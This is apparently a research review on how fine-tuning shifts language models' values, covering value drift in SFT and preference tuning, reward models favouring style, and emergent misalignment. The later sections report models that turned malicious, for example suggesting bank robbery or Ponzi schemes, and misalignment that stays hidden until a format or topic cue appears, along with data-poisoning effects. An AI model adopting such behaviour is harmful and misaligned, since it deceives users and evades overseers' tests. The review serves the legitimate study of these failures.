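If the original model scores 0.60 on honesty and training on politeness raises this to 0.70, the effect is 0.25, because the model has closed a quarter of the gap between its original score and 1. If the honesty score instead falls to 0.45, the effect is −0.25. Calculating this for every pair of trained and tested values gives a 49 by 66 table for each model and training method.

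The group then tried to predict these tables without training on the values in question. One method assumed that values with similar written descriptions would change together, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Another method compared the values' persona vectors. To compute the vector for a value, the researchers gave the model responses that followed the value and responses that opposed it, then took the average difference in its internal activations. This was among the best methods, which reached a correlation of 0.45.

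A correlation of 0.45 is useful but far too weak to rely on for a single pair of values. Similarity is symmetric, but the effects of training are not, so training on politeness may affect honesty more than the reverse. This asymmetry explains only a small part of the shortfall, because the group estimates that a perfect symmetric measure could reach a correlation of 0.89.

Mehri and Schütze's experiment on facts similarly found that the original model's activations predicted what it would generalize. If this holds for ambiguous data, a developer could check before fine-tuning whether accuracy or reassurance lies closer to the behaviour in the examples. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they chose each dataset to teach one known value. Their method predicts what else will change when the intended value is clear, not which of two equally well-supported values a model will adopt.

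The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors kept to their values better after the researchers inserted a contrary reply into the conversation (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this. Like the main experiment, this one measured models only after training.

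### What the studies measured over time

Of these studies, OpenAI's comes closest to following alignment throughout a training stage, because it tracked scores over the steps of reinforcement learning. On the questions from Tice's group, scores stayed level or fell slightly for the model trained on text about good behaviour and for the one given no extra text. The model trained on text about bad behaviour improved for a time and then got worse again. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during training.

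A score that rises and then falls is a reason not to rely on one checkpoint, but it isn't evidence of grokking. The alignment scores changed during OpenAI's reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, which was unrelated to alignment, and nobody designed the data to fit two values.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured how quickly a value can fade. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 examples promoting compassion for animals, written either as documents or as questions and answers, and then trained it on ordinary instruction data. Their test has 26 questions about situations that affect animals.

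| Ordinary examples after the training on compassion | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

*Average compassion scores reported by Brazilek and Tidmarsh.*

The model trained on documents lost most of its advantage within the first 2,500 examples. By 5,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because the other model had improved. Ordinary instruction data contains little about animals, so some of that improvement may reflect better question answering. The comparison also favours the document-trained model at the start, because it trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on only 0.19 million. Still, the figures show that a value can be strong immediately after training and much weaker a few thousand examples later.

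Baines and colleagues found a similar pattern in a programming experiment. They invented a language called Python 4, trained models on documents describing it, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 1,024 examples that used only half of its special rules. As fine-tuning continued, the models followed those rules more often and the other half less often. The experiment tested programming rules, so the result may not extend to values.

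The cheese experiment has no comparable measurements during fine-tuning. Its results would look the same whether the models adopted affordability or pro-America values within the first few hundred cheese chats or first learned only which cheeses to prefer and generalized later. Testing saved checkpoints on art, transport and political questions would distinguish the two.

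## Checkpoint studies of ordinary instruction and preference tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout SFT and preference tuning. They used popular public datasets that nobody had designed to fit two values, so their results show how quickly models pick up values in ordinary practice. The results show much less about which generalization produces those values, because the study has no test that would distinguish between the possible ones.

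### Measuring value drift

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote about values. Bhatia's group rewrote the prompts as questions, sorted them by topic and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They filtered out purely factual questions and drew 50 questions from each topic, 550 in all.

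At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The model's value on a topic $T$ is the average of these estimates over the 250 answers, with one number for each stance $s$:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic and $y$ is one of the model's answers. The labels seem reliable. A manual check of 100 answers gave 92% agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of 25,000 cases.

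Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time measures how soon the change happens. Let $n_{\text{ext}}$ be the number of steps before the stance probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point in the run, and $n_{\text{total}}$ the length of the run. Then

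$$\text{drift time} = \frac{n_{\text{ext}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Drift time means little when the stance hardly moves. In one of the group's runs, opposition to climate action changed by only 0.03 and had a drift time of 0.84, so the apparently late shift could easily be noise. Because drift time is measured from the start of the run, a value of 0.5 could mean a delayed switch or just that the model was still learning its examples.

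### Instruction tuning changes stances quickly

The group fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used two SFT datasets, WildChat, which has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, which has about 47,000 synthetic instruction-following examples. Each run lasted three epochs.

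Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat is the clearest case. On immigration, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that the probability was close to its peak after 9% of training. That is roughly 540 of about 6,000 steps, or just over a quarter of the first epoch, with batches of 128 conversations.

The group saved WildChat checkpoints only every 500 steps, so a drift time of 0.09 means the change was nearly complete at the first checkpoint. It might have taken 50 steps or all 500. Some of the change may also reflect the model learning to answer questions at all, since the researchers had to add "Response:" to the questions to get answers from the base model.

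The same base model trained on Alpaca ended up with different stances. Its probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.15, while its probability of a neutral one rose by only 0.01. Among the examples related to its test questions, the group labelled 72% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but each model picked up its dataset's typical stance.

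Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the group examined more closely, 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. The refusals probably come from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations. They fit a rule such as "don't take sides on contested questions", but they also fit "decline when the topic sounds sensitive", so it is less clear what the WildChat model learned than the label "neutral" suggests.

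A model that only avoids taking sides would answer a factual question, such as how many people moved to Canada last year, while a model that avoids sensitive topics might not. Bhatia's group removed questions of this kind because they wanted to measure values, so the early change in stance is compatible with either rule.

### Why standard preference pairs teach little about values

The group then tuned the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each.

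| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

*Change in the probability of supportive, neutral and opposing answers (in that order) after tuning on UltraFeedback, as reported by Bhatia and colleagues.*

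Most of these changes came early, with drift times between 0.14 and 0.42. Bhatia's group describe the effect as minimal to none. That is fair for PPO on abortion but not for SimPO on climate action, where support rose by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Still, most of the changes are much smaller than the 0.38 in the WildChat case.

The group's explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses usually express nearly the same values. They measured this value gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two responses:

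$$\text{value gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\left[\,p(s \mid y_w) - p(s \mid y_l)\,\right]^2}$$

The gap between two responses is about 1.41 if one is certain to support a topic and the other is certain to oppose it. It is 0.14 if one is 10 percentage points more likely to be supportive and 10 points less likely to be neutral. In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

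Such pairs are ambiguous about values, and the DPO loss shows why they teach so little. Suppose both responses to a question about immigration are neutral, and the model becomes more inclined to give neutral answers. The log ratio $\rho$ then rises by some amount $\delta$ for both responses, and the loss depends only on the difference:

$$\beta\left[(\rho(y_w)+\delta) - (\rho(y_l)+\delta)\right] = \beta\left[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\right]$$

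The loss stays the same, so training doesn't push the model to be more or less neutral. PPO has a similar problem because its reward model is trained on the same pairs, which contain no preference for one stance over another.

*DCRM* (2025), a study of how to judge the quality of preference pairs, supports this account. It compared the differences between chosen and rejected responses with the changes in a model's answers after training, and found that models generally learned each difference in proportion to how often it appeared in the pairs. A value on which the chosen and rejected responses rarely differ should therefore have little effect on the model.

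The cancellation may not be exact in practice, though. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that when the chosen response stays fixed, an online version of DPO performs almost identically to further SFT on the chosen responses. If preference tuning sometimes acts like more SFT, the stance of the chosen responses could influence the model even when the rejected ones share it. The study measured performance, not values, so this is only a possible explanation for the larger changes in the table.

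### Pairs with a controlled value gap

To find out whether the data or the algorithms caused the small changes, Bhatia's group built pairs of responses that expressed opposing values. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one condition they marked the supporting response as chosen, and in the other the opposing one.

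| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

*Change in the probability of the chosen stance for Llama-3-3B, first fine-tuned on WildChat (Bhatia and colleagues).*

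Preference tuning can substantially change a model's stances when the chosen and rejected responses express different ones, at least with DPO. PPO barely changed the model's stances in either direction. Bhatia et al. attribute this to the KL penalty, and PPO did produce larger changes when they weakened the penalty.

Their account of DPO is less convincing. They conclude that it amplifies stances the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. That fits the immigration results fairly well. But on abortion, the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have gone from at most 0.10 to at least 0.90. On climate change, too, DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support. SimPO fits their description better, since it had a clear effect only when the chosen stance was supportive.

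The group suggest that SimPO changes the model less because it stops pushing once the chosen response leads by the required margin. In fact the push fades gradually. If $u$ is the chosen response's lead and $\gamma$ the margin, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,u-\gamma}}$$

which is still 0.5 when the lead equals the margin. A simpler explanation may be the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The group took these settings from earlier work on each method, and their extra experiments varied the KL penalty, DPO's $\beta$ and SimPO's margin. The comparison therefore shows what each method does with its usual settings, and leaves open how much of the difference comes from the loss itself.

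The starting model also matters. In runs that began from Alpaca SFT, when the chosen responses opposed progressive economic and social policies, PPO raised the model's opposition to them by 0.54 and DPO by 0.31. PPO therefore doesn't always preserve what SFT taught. These figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

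With the synthetic pairs, stances changed more slowly relative to the length of the run. On immigration, DPO's drift time for the chosen stance was 0.45 in the supportive condition and 0.56 in the opposing one. But the runs lasted fewer than 900 steps, so both changes were nearly complete within about 500. Nothing in the results indicates that the model fitted the pairs first and changed its stance later.

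### An early stance may not be a settled one

The DPO results also show that a stance adopted early can still change. Llama-3-3B became more neutral on immigration at the start of a run on 256,000 conversations and largely stayed that way until the run ended. Training on fewer than 10,000 preference pairs then moved it about halfway to either side. Its stance had been stable during the first run because nothing in the rest of that run's data opposed it.

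One possible reason is that a model can stop expressing something long before it loses the ability to represent it. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), mainly using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. They did not test values.

In the grammar, a symbol can expand into any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, and these pairs act as synonyms. Four rounds of expansion produce a string of 16 tokens. The researchers pretrained each network on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on strings that used only half of the expansions. A network that has stopped using the other half fits this data equally well whether or not it can still interpret those expansions.

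To tell these apart, Luo's group used separate tests for what the network produced and what it represented. Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in its own strings were ones they later deleted, and this share quickly fell to almost zero. For the representation test, they took a string $x$, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the network's internal activations:

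$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\right]$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the list of $d$ activations, rescaled to a common range. A score near 1 means the network treats the deleted expansion as equivalent to the one it replaced. After the network stopped producing deleted expansions, the score stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. Until then, the network could still use deleted expansions in a string to predict what came next.

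The two changes seem to have different causes. The group used the Adam optimizer, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. Over $t$ steps, a parameter moves about $\eta t$ if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a change driven by consistent steps take three times as long, and one driven by random steps nine times as long.

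Across three learning rates, the change in output followed the first pattern and the change in representation followed the second. The group also modified the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which supports the idea that noise in the updates causes the decay. Weight decay could make the representations decay sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters delayed or prevented this. Neither had much effect on how quickly the output changed.

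The group then retrained one network on the full grammar, starting from different points in its fine-tuning. When retraining started after the network's output had changed but before its representations had, the network relearned most kinds of deleted expansion much faster than an untrained network could learn them. By the end of fine-tuning, most of this advantage was gone.

Luo's group found a similar pattern in a small bilingual model with about 34 million parameters. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. Retraining that began before this deterioration restored its French almost immediately. The group also fine-tuned two larger coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, to use a single formatting style, and saw the separation between output and representation changes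 only "in limited cases".

If stances work the same way, a model that has learned to give neutral answers could keep most of what it needs to argue either side, and a modest amount of new data could make it argue a side again. This would fit the DPO results, but nobody has examined the internals of Bhatia's models to check.

The slow change in Luo's networks came from random noise destroying an ability that the fine-tuning data no longer required. This differs from grokking, in which a better solution replaces a poor one, so it gives no reason to expect a model that has learned to avoid sensitive topics to become even-handed with more training.

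### Whether preference tuning learns style before content

Most standard preference pairs differ in style and hardly at all in values, so a model might learn the style first and any difference in values later. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show this late shift. Most work on style in reward models and DPO tests only the finished model, and the studies that follow training don't score style and values separately at each checkpoint.

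The closest result on the order of learning comes from Im and Li's *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024). They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to say yes or no to statements that express a trait or belief, such as agreeableness or utilitarianism. For each behaviour, they compared the model's internal representations of the statements it should accept with its representations of the statements it should reject. The further apart the two groups were before training, the faster the loss fell.

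They also worked out what happens when a model learns several behaviours at once. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the average representations of the accepted and rejected statements for behaviour $i$. The first DPO update is proportional to the average of these differences, $\bar{b}$, and each behaviour benefits according to its priority level:

$$P_i = \frac{\bar{b}\cdot b_i}{\|\bar{b}\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

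where $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$. Suppose there are two unrelated behaviours, with differences of length 3 and 1. Their priority levels are about 0.95 and 0.11, so the first update helps the clearer behaviour nine times as much. This is the same nine-to-one split as in the gradient starvation example.

When Im and Li trained a model on pairs of behaviours together, it did learn the higher-priority behaviour faster. If length or formatting separates chosen responses from rejected ones more clearly than values do, a model trained with DPO should learn that difference first. But Im and Li didn't test style, and each behaviour had its own training statements, so the model could not learn one as a substitute for another. For the loss curves that test the theory, they trained only the model's final layer.

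Style can be a very good substitute for quality when the chosen responses all come from one source. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined a cheap way of making preference data in which a larger model always writes the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. If the larger model shows some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

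$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of responses and the smaller one in 20%, a rule based only on bullet points is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. The overall figure can also hide stronger cues. If the larger model uses more bullet points in answers about mathematics and fewer in ordinary chat, the two differences may cancel in the average, but a model can still use each one in its own setting.

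Curci's group tuned the small model OLMo2-1B-SFT on two-model pairs of this kind and on a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. The judged dataset raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet models trained on the two-model pairs became better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones during training, and separated them by wider margins. These results show that a model can look increasingly successful on preference data without becoming much better at the tasks. They don't show whether it learned style before anything else.

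Reward models can end up relying on style even when they are able to judge content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong responses in three styles, from short plain answers to long formatted ones. The model preferred the right response 88% of the time when that response had the richer style, 71% when the styles were equal, and 42% when the wrong response had the richer style.

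Comparing answers written in the same style tests whether the reward model can tell which is better. On chat questions, it was right 73% of the time when the styles matched but only 30% when style favoured the wrong answer, so it could often recognize the better answer and still not prefer it. On code, it scored 52% with matched styles, which is close to guessing, so its poor result when style favoured the wrong answer is little evidence of what it prefers. On requests that a model should refuse, it did well in all conditions, scoring 97% even when style favoured the wrong response. A reward model can evidently rely on style in one area and on content in another.

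Wang and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the same pairs, weighting them differently and reversing the preference in about 5% of them. Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% when style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 88% to 74% when it favoured the right one. The dataset could therefore support a less style-driven reward model, but ordinary training had not produced one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a related remedy, which adds pairs labelled as equally good so that the model learns to ignore differences in style between them. Wang's group report results from the end of training, so their figures would not show a temporary preference for content earlier in the run.

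Some evidence suggests that reliance on length grows with training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes two runs that trained a model to produce answers resembling those of human experts. In one, the learned reward stayed fixed, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens over 1,250 steps. In the other, researchers kept updating the reward as the model changed, and length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. The fixed reward did not discourage the model from making its answers longer, even after they had moved away from the lengths that experts used.

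Performance can improve while a surface pattern gets stronger. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model using pairs in which the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one. The model's average benchmark score rose from 49 to 59. But the benchmark also required the model to return only the letter of its answer, and compliance fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. The paper attributes this drop to the pairs, which favoured length and did not reward following instructions.

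Some models trained on reasoning do shift from surface features to content late in training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found across checkpoints that responses became much longer early in training, when performance was often at its weakest, then grew shorter as performance recovered. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reported a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for format. Most models' scores rose sharply as they learned the format, then increased gradually.

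In a third example, *Re²* (2026) trained models to abandon a line of reasoning and start again. Early in training, models tended to restart for superficial reasons, such as an attempt becoming very long. Later, their decisions depended more on whether the approach was sound. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the researchers' reading of individual cases.

Reasoning is probably a favourable setting for such a shift because problems usually have answers that someone can check. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned only the format still loses reward whenever its answer is wrong, so better reasoning can raise its reward. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on reasoning improved a model even when both responses in every pair were wrong, and that the best and worst mixtures of right and wrong responses differed by only 1.1 points. But those responses could differ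 in the quality of their reasoning. Two responses that express the same value give a model no comparable signal about which value to hold, however long it trains on them.

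## Checkpoint studies of narrow harmful fine-tuning

Standard preference data usually changes a model's stances only a little, but a few thousand harmful examples can change its behaviour on nearly every subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests in which every answer contained a hidden security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Several groups have since tracked how it develops during training, and their studies are among the best evidence on when a model's values change.

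### Bad advice that fits two rules

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned.

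The bad car advice fits both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about cars", and a broad one, "be harmful in general". Asking the model about other subjects tests which rule it learned. Nobody intends either rule, and a model that follows the broad one also gives bad car advice. Honesty and agreeableness, by contrast, call for opposite answers when a user is wrong.

Wang and Dupré la Tour's group offer one explanation for why a model would adopt the broad rule. They found an internal feature in GPT-4o that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. In Bayesian terms, the broad rule starts with good prior odds. *What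 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the broad solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one. That would fit the circuit-efficiency account of grokking.

"Be harmful in general" is only an approximate description of what these models learn, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activations to compare 822 test prompts with the training prompts. The further a prompt was from the average training prompt, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it is probably weaker for single prompts, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination. The format of the data also mattered,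 since misalignment fell by about half when they rewrote advice as code completions with the same content.

Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also differ greatly in what they do wrong. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by scoring eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination.

### Training loss and broad misalignment

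Zhang and colleagues compared how well models fit the narrow data with how they behaved elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Phi-4 on datasets that included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. In most cases, broad misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. The relationship was noisier at low losses, and in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

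The correlation between lower loss and broad misalignment doesn't show that models must become broadly misaligned to fit the data well, because longer training and higher learning rates both lower the loss and move the model further from where it started. The broad rule could still be part of how these models learn the data.

The group then looked for runs that fitted the data equally well without becoming as misaligned. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the financial advice. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others moved it up and down in cycles. If run $A$ has training loss $L_A$ and an average alignment score $S_A$ out of 100, their measure is

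$$\text{maximum score difference} = \max_{A,B:\;L_A<L_B}\left(S_A-S_B\right)$$

A large value would mean that some run had both a lower loss and much better behaviour than another.

| Number of test questions | Maximum difference in harmlessness score |
|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 2.1 |

*Results on subsets of one set of questions about harmful topics (Zhang and colleagues).*

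One schedule appeared to give a much safer model when tested on 24 questions, but the difference almost disappeared with 320. The largest of many noisy differences will usually be well above zero, so most of the gap on the small test was probably noise. On a separate set of 200 ordinary user questions, the largest difference was about 4 points.

This null result concerns only the learning-rate schedule, tested on one model and one dataset with LoRA fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also say that the schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions, and the training curves they show ended close together. Training with a different constraint or different data might therefore still produce a narrow solution.

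### When broad misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the narrow skill and the broad misalignment appear at the same time in training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch of about 40 steps, mostly with two seeds, and saved about eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and compared the completions with those of a copy trained on secure code.

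Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their secure copies with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. To date the change, the researchers found the last checkpoint without a significant difference and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

$$\text{task progress} = 100\times\frac{C_0-C_t}{C_0-C_{\text{final}}}$$

Here $C_t$ is the security of the model's code at step $t$, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code.

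| Model | Last safe step | Task progress at that step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |

*Runs on insecure code that became broadly misaligned (Schreiber and Goldstein).*

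On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became detectably misaligned. The broad misalignment was late in that it followed the narrow skill, but this differs from grokking. The models saw each example only once, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned after about 1,000 examples but clearly misaligned soon afterwards. Its task score may have reached its ceiling while the loss was still falling, so it may not have finished fitting the data.

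The method is also biased towards late onset dates. It can miss a real change that is too small to be statistically significant, and because the researchers worked backwards from the end of training, one noisy checkpoint could make the onset look later than it was.

When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the progress. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because questions about harm and safety are much closer to medical advice than to code. They call the late pattern "Solve-Then-Generalize" and the early one "Generalize-First", and treat them as ends of a spectrum.

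Changing only the seed could change whether a model shifted early or late. In the code experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful almost immediately with one seed, at 6% of task progress, but with the other it stayed truthful until it had learned the whole task. Llama-3.1-70B also became less truthful early with one seed and late with the other. A single run on ambiguous data is therefore weak evidence about timing, just as it is about which rule the model ends up with.

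Misalignment can also return after a method seems to have prevented it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on internal features associated with misalignment. The penalty worked well for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for more epochs.

### Looking for a sudden transition

If a model switched abruptly from a narrow rule to a broad one, the switch might be visible in its gradients or weights. Schreiber and Goldstein describe how Arnold and Lörch (2025) tried to separate the phases of the behaviour change. In that study, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

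A group led by Turner had reported a sharp turn in the direction of the LoRA weights around the time a model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. If $v_t$ is a vector of LoRA weights at step $t$, their measure of turning is

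$$c_t=\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

The measure is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, where the gradients also had a small peak, but neither coincided with a change in the misalignment rate. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

The group studied one model and one dataset, and tested behaviour only every 25 steps with eight questions. Still, developers can't assume that a peak in the gradients marks the moment when a model changes its values.

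### The order in which harmful traits appear

*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) has the most frequent measurements, taken at every second training step for a total of 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9,986 medical examples and, separately, on 7,444 mathematical ones. Each dataset had a normal, a mildly flawed and a strongly flawed version. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

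With the flawed medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2. Malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16, 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. With the mathematical data, hallucination rose above 60 but malice stayed close to zero.

Park and colleagues report that hallucination has a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints and propose using it as a warning. Judging by the onset figures, the lead seems shorter, at 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. Either way, malice appeared very early in the medical runs, with no long period when the model was only wrong about medicine.

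The judge may also have detected hallucination before malice because the training data, wrong medical advice, already contains made-up facts. Coherence on the prompts that test for malice fell by 25% in the medical runs, so some of the bad answers may reflect a damaged model.

The order may not hold for other models or tests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments, misalignment appeared early, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell late or not at all. Repeating misconceptions isn't the same as making up facts, but the two results make it hard to treat untruthfulness in general as an early warning of misalignment.

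### Adding clean data

One possible remedy is to mix in good examples. Wang and Dupré la Tour's group kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature linked to questionable characters was already more active at 5%, where the tests found no misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that such tests can miss misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions with and without an instruction to write its answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure examples.

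| Share of insecure code | Ordinary questions | Questions with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

*Rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4o (Dubiński and colleagues).*

The helpful conversations rule out "be harmful everywhere", but they also fit a third rule, "be harmful when the prompt looks like the insecure examples". Some models trained first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, instead of on a mix of the two, were still misaligned when prompts contained cues from the code.

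The cue for misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. After fine-tuning on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 9% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect, though it tested small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls.

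### Forgetting as an alternative explanation

Most of these experiments start from models that developers have already aligned. Fine-tuning on any data can damage earlier training, so a model may become harmful partly because it forgets its alignment training. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.

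Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, makes the most direct case that fine-tuning on insecure code undid alignment training and brought back the base model's behavior. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model and one fine-tuned on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models assigned similarly high probabilities to a reply in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the aligned model assigned it a much lower probability.

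Several results suggest forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control dataset with the same prompts but good answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on the same subject was not enough to cause it. This is stronger evidence against ordinary forgetting than against Giordani's view, since harmful answers could be especially good at undoing alignment.

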